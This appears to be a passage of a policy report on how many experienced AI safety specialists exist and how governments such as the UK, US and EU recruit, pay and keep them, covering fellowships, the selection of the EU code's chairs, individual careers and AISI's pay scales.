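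The date of each researcher's first safety paper would be a better record than a survey, because anyone could check it. Silva and Oduro's 34 conference papers from 2020 allow a rough estimate. If each paper had five authors, which is a guess, and nobody appeared twice, there would be 170 people, close to the 154 technical staff in the table above. Many early researchers published outside those conferences, so a full count would have to identify each researcher's first safety paper in any outlet.

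### A range for planning

If growth and losses are steady, the share of people with long experience stays the same as the field grows, so the 2025 shares can be applied to 2026. With 10% losses, the formula gives a share of about 20%, and the lowest estimate from founding dates gives about 9%. The planning figure for the field in late 2026 is 2,000 people, so roughly 200 to 400 would have five or more years of experience.

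The true number could lie outside that range. The smallest plausible field, 1,300 people, combined with the lower share gives about 120. The largest, 3,000, with no losses gives about 1,000. The estimates for ten years' experience are much smaller. If Daniel's recollection is right, between ten and thirty of the people who worked on existential risk in 2015 were still in the field in 2025. Even if the 2015 field was twice as large as he remembers, no more than sixty would have remained.

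These figures are worldwide and include people at AI companies, people who already work for governments and people who have no interest in giving advice.

### Counting experience from other fields

Many people bring relevant experience to AI safety from an earlier career. On the panel *Current Issues in AI Safety*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gillian Hadfield, who had taught law for 35 years, said she had worked almost exclusively on AI for the last six or seven years, after a much longer career in law and economics. Robert Trager was a political science professor with a different research agenda when a friend persuaded him to visit the AI governance researchers at Oxford in 2019. They told him the world needed a technical solution to alignment because nobody had a solution to world peace. He thought this made no sense, since social and technical solutions often have to work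 together, and he joined the field because he disagreed with so much of what he had heard about politics.

In 2019 Trager had not yet worked in the field, so the formula would have counted him as a beginner. Yet he could already correct people with more years in the field about how states behave. Someone from arms control or computer security might similarly correct them about whether inspectors could verify a treaty or whether a company could stop spies from stealing its models.

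Counting such experience raises the total, but nobody has measured by how much. Suppose a third of the people with under five years in AI safety had previously spent five years in machine learning, security, law or arms control. On McAleese's figures with 10% losses, that would add about 300 people to the 217, for a total of more than 500. The one-third share is invented, but the example shows that the total may depend more on which careers count than on the growth rate.

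Machine learning would probably supply the largest group. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical work would do most to prevent severe harm from AI. Of the 43 respondents (out of 53) who gave details of their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main area of expertise, and only 7% named public policy or governance. Many people in the machine learning industry would meet a five-year minimum. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports interviews with 57 AI practitioners whose experience in AI, as of 2021, ranged from none to forty years, with a median of five and a mean of nine.

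Some studies use looser definitions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 "AI experts" that admitted anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or one year of professional work in it. An official who reads that "experts" hold some view should check how much experience they had, and in what field.

### Whether five years is a sensible bar

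The main argument against a five-year bar is that the systems keep changing. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, made this point in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of 17 interviews with specialists. He said that not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. By the time of the interviews, most of the attention had moved to language models. A researcher who had spent years on game-playing systems would have had to relearn a great deal. For a question about how current AI agents get round their restrictions, two years of testing such agents may be more useful than eight years of mostly theoretical work. Several of McLean's interviewees thought the field had relied too much on theoretical argument.

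But Filan did not conclude that the older experience was useless. He suspected that people who expected language models to lead all the way to general intelligence were repeating the AlphaGo mistake. Someone who watched one confident expectation fail has a reason to question the next. People who joined the field after language models took over have to learn about that failure second-hand. Much of an adviser's work also changes more slowly than the models do. For example, an experiment needs a proper comparison whatever system it tests, and a promise a company made four years ago is still worth checking.

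Experienced people also know whom to recruit. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit. One respondent wanted the field to put more effort into attracting people who could start and run organisations and bring other experienced people with them, and thought this much more important than recruiting juniors. Commenters objected that the summit favoured one cluster of opinion and that its attendees varied too much in seniority to all be called "leaders".

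Requiring five years of experience also favors people with certain opinions. In late 2026, it admits only those who joined the field by late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. On the FAR.AI panel, David Krueger said that ChatGPT finally stopped people from dismissing concern about AI as a crazy idea that only a few researchers took seriously. Those who joined earlier did so when most of their colleagues thought the concern was odd, so they are probably more worried than later arrivals and more likely to know one another. A panel of only veterans might therefore not represent the range of views in the field.

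Long experience is also a poor sign of seniority. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had six years' experience and was still a student. In AE Studio's sample, 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation, although most respondents had been involved for less than two years.

The experience required should therefore depend on the job. To test a new model, a department needs someone who has recently tested similar ones, and a minimum number of years would exclude good candidates for no benefit. A standing adviser has to tell ministers whether an alarming result is new or whether a proposed safeguard has failed before, so five years is a reasonable requirement, with room for exceptions such as Trager in 2019. Requiring ten years in AI safety would leave the department with a few dozen candidates worldwide.

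## How researchers come to advise governments, and how soon

A researcher may take a few weeks or most of a year to start advising a government, depending on the route.

AISI, the main American and European fellowships and the EU AI Office all ask for relevant work or proof of expertise, but none requires a minimum number of years in AI safety. A person can therefore reach an advisory post after a long career in another field, or soon after university.

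### Direct hiring

According to its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute (AISI) hires technical staff through one procedure and everyone else through another. A technical applicant sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test at home, and has two to four interviews, one of them with the institute's leaders. A policy applicant has the same number of interviews and sometimes gives a presentation or does a task at home.

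AISI can hire technical staff from almost any country and sponsor their visas, but its policy staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status. Some jobs also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence for the lower levels of clearance and ten for the highest. A foreign specialist may therefore be able to test models for the British government years before being cleared to see its most secret material.

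One advertisement, for the *Misuse Red Team* at the AI Security Institute (AISI), closed on 30 September 2026. The team tries to get models to help with dangerous tasks and passes its findings to developers, British officials and other governments, so its researchers also give advice. Candidates could expect up to six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical test, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. AISI wanted people who had done hands-on research with large language models and published at leading conferences. It was open to hiring at every level from junior to principal scientist and set no minimum years of experience.

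### Secondment

Secondments have no standard application. The host and the employer agree on a person and a period, often because someone in the host office already has a person in mind. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford with no technical training, describes his own secondment in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He had taught a course on ethics and technology with a computer scientist before Stanford lent him to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) for a little over nine months, from April 2024 to 17 January 2025.

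Reich said one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, so the Department of Commerce had to staff it with money left over in its budget. American law lets universities and foundations pay people who work as full-time federal employees. Reich, a political scientist, found this arrangement strange.

He seriously considered staying, but he was on sabbatical, had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching in September, and was unsure what would happen to the institute under a new administration. A department that borrows an academic should expect to lose them when they have to return to their university, even if the work is unfinished.

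Think tanks also lend staff to governments. Markus Anderljung, who directs policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked for a time in the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. He advised on the UK's approach to regulating AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page about him. He later helped draft the EU's code of practice.

### Placement fellowships

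The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks in Washington. The call for its 2027 cohort appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, have interviews, take a short paid work test and give references. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They spend April and May finding a host with Horizon's help, and most start in the summer.

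Horizon wants applicants with expertise in the technology, which they can show through coursework, a job, research, policy writing or "deep self-study", but it does not require policy experience. Its junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD, can go only to think tanks. Fellows placed in agencies or Congress have at least three years of relevant work, or a PhD. For 2027 Horizon added a senior level for people with about twelve years of work, including extensive leadership, though all of those years could have been outside AI safety. It expects senior fellows to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

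According to a Horizon job advertisement on MisuJob, the 2026 cohort of 35 fellows is its largest so far, and a shortage of programme staff is the biggest limit on further growth. Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, which has served more than 60 people since 2025 and offers grants of up to $100,000 each to help them move into AI policy.

TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of Congress, is stricter about experience but less strict about subject. It asks early-career applicants for two to six years of experience after a first degree and mid-career applicants for at least eight, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources* page. Graduate study counts towards both, so someone who has just finished a five-year PhD qualifies without having held a job. Applicants write two essays and a policy memo. Reviewers read these without knowing the applicants'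 names, then invite the best to a 20-minute interview followed by a 45-minute one. The process takes eight to ten weeks and ends with reference checks.

TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress makes law and about three more choosing an office, where they read bills, meet interested groups and advise colleagues on technology. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Khan, who manages the programme's recruitment, says that many fellows arrive with no experience of government and that this is an advantage for many of them. She may be right about the energy they bring, but their offices will have to teach them how government works. The fellowship also covers climate, energy and public services, so not all of the nearly 140 people it has placed since 2015 are AI specialists.

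In Europe, the Talos Network runs a fellowship in AI policy. Applicants send a CV and short essays, complete a test task of about 90 minutes and an automated interview of about 30, and then speak to a member of staff. Some are also interviewed by the host. Fellows take an eight-week online course, attend a week of meetings in Brussels, and may then get a paid placement of four to six months. Hosts are typically policy organisations such as the think tank The Future Society, so many fellows advise officials from outside government. In a fundraising post, Talos Network put the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000. It also runs a programme for experienced professionals, with a placement track that requires at least eight years' experience, according to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2026).

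Both American programmes report good results, but they measure them differently. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. TechCongress says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and other non-profits, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. It also says that 30 of its 123 fellows (24%) had become full-time congressional staff by June 2025. Horizon's figure may include jobs at think tanks, where many of its fellows start, so it doesn't show that Horizon keeps more people in government. An official could find out whether fellows stay by asking each programme how many are on a government payroll two years after their fellowship.

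### Briefings and testimony

Researchers give briefings by invitation. An official or a member of a legislator's staff invites a researcher because of a published paper, an employer's reputation or a mutual acquaintance. Committees usually choose their witnesses in a similar way. Giving advice may take an hour, and it requires no minimum experience.

Junior staff often have a say in these invitations. TechCongress fellows have helped to organise hearings and write letters of inquiry to companies and agencies, and all meet academics, campaigners and company staff during their first three weeks. A fellow two years out of university may therefore help suggest which experts a committee should hear. If she came from AI safety, she will know the field's leading researchers, but she may know few people who have run a safety regime in another industry.

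Think tanks also give newcomers an early route to officials. Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks, and much of a think tank's work is writing for officials and meeting them. Someone with a year's experience can therefore contribute to a briefing that reaches a minister's office under a well-known organisation's name. Readers can find out how much experience is behind a briefing by asking who did the research as well as who signed it.

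### How long each route takes

| Route | Experience required | Usual length | From application deadline to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff | Research record; no minimum in years | An ordinary job | Varies |
| Secondment | Agreed case by case | Agreed case by case; about nine months for Reich | No deadline |
| Horizon, junior fellow | Typically under 3 years of work and no PhD | 6 months | Nine months or more |
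| Horizon, fellow | 3 years of relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months, sometimes renewed | Nine months or more |
| Horizon, senior fellow | About 12 years, with leadership | 12 months, sometimes renewed | Nine months or more |
| TechCongress, early career | 2 to 6 years, including graduate study | 10 to 11 months | Six months, then up to six weeks to join an office |
| TechCongress, mid-career | At least 8 years, including graduate study | 12 to 13 months | Six months, then up to six weeks to join an office |
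| Chair or vice-chair, EU code of practice | Proven expertise; no minimum in years | About seven months planned, unpaid | Five weeks |
| Briefing or testimony | None fixed | Often a single meeting | No deadline |

An office that has to decide something next month can't get a new fellow in time unless a cohort is already arriving. It has to rely on its own staff, a briefing or someone it can borrow quickly. Horizon runs a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for this problem. The program places people with policy or government experience into the executive branch as soon as possible.

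### Choosing the chairs of the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation and have a policy on copyright. Companies whose models pose systemic risks must also test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly, so the EU AI Office oversaw the writing of a code of practice to spell them out. Companies can rely on the code to show they comply with the Act.

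More than 1,400 people took part, according to the European Commission, and 13 independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing risks, technical ways to reduce them, and how companies manage risk internally. The experts had to read everyone's comments, decide what to do with them and write the next draft. An opinion piece on Euronews (2024), published the day after applications closed, called them the "de facto pen holders" and argued that their independence would be crucial to the code's credibility. The AI Office and a board of member states would judge whether the finished code was adequate.

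The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out how it would choose them. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer through an online form until 25 August 2024, and had to send a CV and declare their interests. The office would judge them on three criteria:

- Expertise in the subject of at least one working group, which they could show through jobs, publications, degrees, research projects or awards.
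- Ability to do the job, for example because they had combined many people's comments or run large discussions before.
- Independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect their judgement.

The published procedure included no interview or test. The work was unpaid and took time every week, with some intensive periods, between September 2024 and April 2025. The independence rule in effect excluded people at AI companies, and few people can do months of unpaid work without support from a university, a non-profit or their own savings.

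The Commission announced its choices on 30 September, five weeks after the deadline. In the announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, it said it had prioritized expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. The call had not listed the last two as criteria. Neither the call nor the announcement gives the number of volunteers, so readers can't tell from them whether the office turned down many senior people or had few to choose from.

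The announcement includes a short biography of each expert. Sorted by career stage, they look like this:

| Career stage, from the biography | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| PhD candidate or postdoctoral researcher | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear, with no dates or academic rank | 0 | 4 |
| Professor, institute director or former member of parliament | 5 | 1 |

At least three and at most seven of the 13 were early in their careers. Nitarshan Rajkumar and Anka Reuel were still working on their PhDs, at Cambridge and Stanford, and Marta Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Only two of the biographies give the length of a career, which is too few to calculate a median in years. Those two people, the AI researcher Nuria Oliver and the copyright lawyer Alexander Peukert, each had about 25 years' experience.

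All three early-career experts worked in the groups on risk and its management, which had nine members in total. The group on transparency and copyright had nobody who was clearly early in their career, and both of its copyright specialists were law professors. Research on the risks of general-purpose models is too new to have produced many people with decades of experience, as copyright law has. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the AI Office chose senior people where it could find them.

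The office paired its younger experts with older ones. Rajkumar worked under Yoshua Bengio. Reuel, whose research was on technical governance, worked under Marietje Schaake, who had spent ten years in the European Parliament. A government that can't find one person with both technical knowledge and political experience could copy this arrangement.

### Seven dated careers

The best measure of how fast people advance would be the time between starting work on AI safety and first advising a government. Official biographies seldom include enough information to calculate this, because they list posts but not when a person began to work mainly on safety. The table therefore uses the earliest relevant date supported by an official page, a news report or the person's own account. The resulting intervals measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

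| Person | Earlier date | Later date | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Zacherl | 2023: helps set up AISI's technical research team | September 2024: vice-chair, EU code | About 1 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | About August 2022: becomes a UK policy adviser | September 2024: vice-chair, EU code | 2 |
| Jade Leung | 2023: helps set up AISI | By mid-2026: Prime Minister's adviser on AI | Under 3 |
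| Xander Davies | About 2023: leaves Harvard, if he graduated at 22 | By mid-2026: leads a red team at AISI | About 3 |
| Rob Reich | 2017 or 2018: starts working alongside AI researchers | April 2024: joins the US institute | 6 or 7 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 2014: starts working on AI and machine learning | 2024: joins AISI | 10 |
| Marietje Schaake | 2009: enters the European Parliament | September 2024: chair, EU code | 15 |

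These seven cases were hand-picked, so they show that some people advance this quickly or this slowly, but not how often it happens. Four of the seven are fast cases, partly because young people in powerful posts attract attention, while newspapers rarely write about a civil servant who joins an AI team at 45.

Rajkumar's is the best documented of the fast cases. He had been a software engineer at startups and a researcher at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that he spent two years as a policy adviser to the UK's technology department and its predecessor, was a founding member of AISI and was a leading figure behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The Commission's biography gives his title as senior policy adviser to the Secretary of State. He announced his departure on 5 August 2024, and eight weeks later the EU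 named him a vice-chair. Within about two years, and without having finished his PhD, he had helped to create the UK's testing institute and begun drafting rules for the EU.

A 2026 New York Times story, carried by The Indian Express, describes Davies as a 25-year-old American who leads a red team at AISI. After Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI's September advertisement specifies that he and Eric Winsor jointly lead the misuse team, which is part of a larger red team. He therefore does not run all of AISI's testing, though he has a great deal of responsibility for someone his age.

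Leung went from helping to set up AISI to advising the Prime Minister in under three years. On 23 September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that she was stepping back for personal reasons from two full-time jobs, as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, and would combine part-time advice with a fellowship at Stanford. The notice covers only her time in government, so she may have worked on AI governance for much longer.

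Irving came to government much later in his career. *Why I joined AISI* describes the ten years he worked on AI and machine learning before his first government job, including time leading safety-related teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He may have started with other kinds of machine learning, so he had at most ten years of experience in safety. He told Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, that he had watched progress on alignment fall far behind progress on capabilities. He concluded that AI companies could not easily put safety first even if they wanted to, and that he should work on coordination instead. Unlike a new graduate, he could give ministers a first-hand account of the commercial pressure inside two AI companies.

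Paul Christiano joined the US institute on the same day as Reich, who describes him as its chief technology officer. He is not in the table because Reich doesn't say when Christiano began his safety work, but AI Watch lists ten organisations for him, which suggests he wasn't new to the field.

### Why newcomers move up quickly

Demand for advisers jumped between late 2023 and the end of 2024. The UK opened its institute in November 2023, the US chose a director for its own in February 2024, and the EU began recruiting people to draft its code that summer. People who join a new organisation early often become senior in it simply because others arrive after them. Reich thinks he was about the fifth person at the American institute. Zacherl helped build two of AISI's teams when it was starting. When the Commission looked for experts a year later, almost nobody else in Europe had that experience.

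The number of experienced specialists could not grow as fast. A government that wants to hire ten people with at least five years in the field has perhaps 200 to 400 to choose from worldwide, while hundreds of capable people with two or three years' experience would gladly take the job.

In some parts of the field, two or three years is also most of the experience anyone could have. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Testing whether a chatbot's safeguards can stop a determined attacker became a job only after companies released chatbots with safeguards, so Davies's older colleagues could not have spent the 2010s doing this work.

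Another reason, Reich suggests, is that the profession has few settled standards to learn. He contrasted AI research with medicine and law, which have many more norms about what a responsible professional does, and complained that companies improvised their own tests and called them red teaming. A newcomer to drug regulation would have to master decades of rules on clinical trials before advising anyone about them, whereas a bright newcomer to AI testing can read most of what matters in a year or so and then help write the first standards. But with so few standards, neither the newcomer nor the official has much to check the newcomer's advice against.

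AISI promises talented and driven recruits in its advertisements that "you'll own important problems early". This is a sensible offer, since its pay stops at £145,000 for most staff, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. A recent graduate who takes such a job gives up a possible fortune, but a 45-year-old may also have to give up an income that a family already depends on.

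Rules on conflicts of interest can cost older candidates more as well. The EU barred chairs from having financial interests that could affect their judgement, and TechCongress makes fellows sign a statement that covers the interests of partners and dependants. Few 25-year-olds own much that these rules would apply to. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by mid-2026 the press expected it to reach $900 billion. Hogarth, who is 44, said he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

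## Hiring and keeping experts inside government

Since 2023 or 2024, the UK, the US and the EU have been trying to build their own staffs of AI safety specialists, with very different budgets, legal powers and employment rules. The British attempt is the easiest to follow because Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, published progress reports with figures.

### What 150 years of experience means

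Camrose (2023) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the British government had announced £100 million in start-up funding in April 2023 for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. When Hogarth became its chair in June, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience.

Eleven weeks later, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced a team with "over 50 years of collective experience". On 30 October, Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, reported a total of 150 years. By then the Taskforce had chosen this total as its measure of progress. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 168 years and called the total the institute's core KPI (key performance indicator).

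A total of this kind goes up with every new recruit, even an inexperienced one. Dividing it by the number of researchers would give an average, but the September and October reports don't include a headcount. An undated parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament gives the number as 14. It uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which the team had only from September to November 2023, so the answer probably dates from that autumn.

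| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 7 September 2023 | 14, if the undated answer fits this date | Over 50 years | About 3.6 years |
| 30 October 2023 | 14, if the undated answer fits this date | 150 years | 10.7 years |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | 7.3 years |

The 14 researchers therefore averaged either three and a half or nearly eleven years' experience, depending on which report the headcount belongs with. The later report seems more likely, because Hogarth said the team had tripled its capacity between the two. But an average of 10.7 years in "frontier AI research" would mean the typical member had started in early 2013, only months after deep learning began to attract wide attention. The Taskforce probably also counted experience in other kinds of machine learning, or included people whom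 the parliamentary answer left out.

Even one person's experience can be hard to count. When Geoffrey Irving joined as a research director, Hogarth credited him with eight years in machine learning, but Irving's own figure is ten. Neither figure measures his years in AI safety.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose four of the 14 researchers had 25 years' experience each and the other ten had five. The total would be 150 years, an average of almost 11, but most of the team would have only five. If one of the four veterans then left and five people with five years each joined, the total would still be 150, although the team had lost a quarter of its senior members.

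Something like this may have happened over the winter. If the team had 14 researchers in October, it grew by nine people by February, but its total experience grew by only 18 years, about two years for each extra person. Some recruits may have had much more experience than that, since experienced people left during the same months.

The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) gives a headcount of over 30 technical researchers but not their total experience. A headcount is easier to check than total experience, but it doesn't show how many people could lead a team. An official who wants to know that should ask for the median years of experience in AI safety, how many people have five years or more, and how many left in the past year.

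### How AISI grew

Some of the Taskforce's first researchers had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety, and others at Microsoft or DeepMind. The Taskforce borrowed much of its senior expertise from other organisations. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on an advisory board. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology, came on secondment. ARC Evals (now METR), the security company Trail of Bits and other outside organisations helped with the testing.

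Some of the early senior people soon left their posts. David Krueger returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whose recruitment Hogarth announced in October, had stepped down as a research director by February, partly to focus on other projects.

Hogarth came from the technology industry, and joked in his first report that he was still learning to speak "civil service". The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, already knew how the civil service worked. He had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team, and he had a reputation for recruiting good teams. A new technical unit needs someone with that knowledge early on, because researchers don't know how to get a post approved or a contract signed.

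Once AISI had a few well-known researchers, it could use them to attract others. When Hogarth began hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that the Taskforce would ever recruit someone like Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth was inviting applicants to work with Irving, Gal, Jade Leung and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind in its early days.

Hogarth's target was for AISI to have 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of 2024, and McAleese estimated that it had 50 in September 2025. In September 2026 an opinion column in Mint reported more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. An earlier news story in The Indian Express reported roughly 100 employees of all kinds. The institute may have grown between the two articles, or one journalist may have used a looser definition. Either way, AISI is several times larger than in early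 2024, when it had 23 technical researchers.

Its leadership has been less stable. In mid-2026 AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Leung gave up her full-time post in September, and by November two other people were signing letters as directors. Hogarth has provided some continuity since the start, but a minister who relied on the institute's leaders for advice in the spring would have been dealing with different people by winter.

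### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) began with no money of its own. Reich contrasts this with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, which gave the institute's parent department enough money to build a large team. He guessed that 20 to 25 people were in the room at a staff retreat in the summer of 2024.

That wasn't far behind the UK, where AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. But CAISI now gets about $10 million a year, while AISI gets £66 million (about $88 million). Assuming each CAISI employee costs $250,000 including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts.

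An office that Congress hasn't authorised is also easier for a new administration to cut or close. In March 2025, two months after the change of president, Reich believed that the vast majority of the people hired under Biden were still at the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, and a few others, including Reich, had left by choice. He worried that the new administration's cuts to probationary employees across the government might accidentally cut most of the institute's staff. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and the institute was barely a year old, so nearly everyone there was on probation. He hoped that its national security focus, which included testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, would protect it under either party.

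Reich's account ends there, so it doesn't cover how many people stayed after the government renamed the institute. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), one commentator's view of the government as a whole, called in late October for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. An official who plans to rely on CAISI's tests should ask it how many technical staff it has, how many have left since January 2025, and how many are on another organisation's payroll.

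### The EU AI Office

Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office can enforce the law, so its staff need to be able to challenge the companies' experts. Developers of the most capable models must tell the office when a model in training is about to cross the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Those that have signed the code of practice also send it their safety plans and a report on each model that poses such a risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the code seldom specifies which safeguards a company must use. The company chooses measures it considers "appropriate" or "state of the art" and explains why.

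Someone at the AI Office then has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. A recent graduate could check that the report covers every required topic, but would find it much harder to tell a company's head of safety that her tests were too weak. The work is also growing, because a recent amendment to the Act makes the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as for the model itself. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that regulating AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide.

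The office also has less freedom than AISI to hire. It belongs to the European Commission, whose staff are on a common pay scale set in EU law, so the office can't create its own allowance for AI specialists. The Commission chooses permanent officials through open competitions and hires other specialists on fixed-term contracts. Both routes normally require EU citizenship, which rules out most people working in London and San Francisco. The office can also borrow experts from national governments, which continue to pay their salaries.

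McAleese's 2025 list has 135 FTEs for AISI, CAISI and the AI Office together. AISI's technical staff account for 50 of those, so the other two bodies had at most 85 between them. AISI took about three years to reach 100 people, and it could recruit technical staff from almost anywhere and pay them on a special scale. If the AI Office wanted 100 people in its safety unit alone, and all of them had to have five years in the field, it would need between a quarter and a half of the 200 to 400 such people in the world. It would have to fill most of the posts with less experienced people or specialists from other fields, and choose its senior staff carefully.

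### Special pay scales

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants by adding an allowance to a normal civil service salary. Its advertisement for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July 2026, gives the pay scale. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, but nothing on the allowance. The pension column in the table is calculated from those figures.

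| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |

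At level 7 the allowance nearly doubles the salary, but it doesn't count towards the pension. If the whole £145,000 counted, the employer would contribute about £42,000 a year, so staff miss out on about £20,000 a year in employer pension contributions.

The pay scale also seems slow to change. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an apparently older AISI advertisement, lists a base salary of £35,720 at level 3, £4,130 less than in July 2026. The allowance was £4,130 higher, so total pay was the same. When the base salary rose, staff got about £1,200 more in pension but no increase in take-home pay.

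These salaries compare well with those of other public-interest research jobs. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised fixed-term research posts in August at £45,505 to £51,465, and senior ones at £57,000 to £58,482. AISI's lowest salary is 11% above the top of that senior range, so an academic would usually earn more by moving to AISI.

A researcher at a leading AI company would usually take a large pay cut to join AISI. The Indian Express reports that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but doesn't specify whether these were for one year or several. AISI's top salary for most staff is about $195,000. A $2 million package spread over four years comes to $500,000 a year, about two and a half times that salary, but paid in a single year it is about ten times as much. To compare AISI with a particular company,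 an official should add one year's worth of any shares to the company's advertised salary and include the pension on both sides.

AISI could afford to pay more. If it had 100 technical staff, all on the top salary, their pay and pensions would come to about £16.7 million, a quarter of its annual budget. Giving each another £50,000 would cost £5 million, or less than 8% of the budget. The main obstacle is probably that AISI is part of the civil service. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the science department, which got £240 million in 2025. An official elsewhere in that department with a base salary of £74,605 may do equally difficult work without an allowance, and a larger gap would be harder to justify.

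AISI can offer experts benefits other than pay. In the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth admitted that "we can't compete on compensation" and said the Taskforce would compete on its mission instead. The July advertisement also promises early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and do research without pressure to make products. These benefits also cost money, but they don't affect anyone else's pay scale.

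Reich disliked the idea that public service was a sacrifice. When someone at the American retreat thanked the staff for giving up better-paid jobs in industry, he answered that they were working for a legitimate democratic government on the most consequential technology of the century, and asked whether anyone would prefer to work at a bad startup. That argument may persuade a young researcher, but an older one with a mortgage may still need the higher salary.

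### Fast appointment

Candidates for some jobs at AISI face up to six selection stages, and a good researcher may accept a company's offer before the last stage. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports the views of Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI who now runs research programmes at a non-profit. He thinks even well-meant practices, such as hiding candidates' names or giving every panel the same questions, can make people with niche technical skills harder to spot. In such a small field, a panel that cannot see an applicant's name may not realise that the applicant wrote the paper the whole team relies on.

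AISI has tried a faster hiring system called Class Approvals, which Wallich says keeps the usual interviews and oversight. The name suggests that officials approve a whole class of jobs at once instead of one by one. If so, the system saves time mostly on paperwork, and selection is no less careful.

Other shortcuts are riskier. A department that appoints people its leaders already know can fill posts in days, but it will tend to get people from one circle who share the same opinions. It should still check every candidate's financial interests before appointing them. The Taskforce hired very quickly but kept its department's normal rules on conflicts of interest, and the government's standard rules on which jobs staff could take after leaving also applied.

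### Clearance and citizenship

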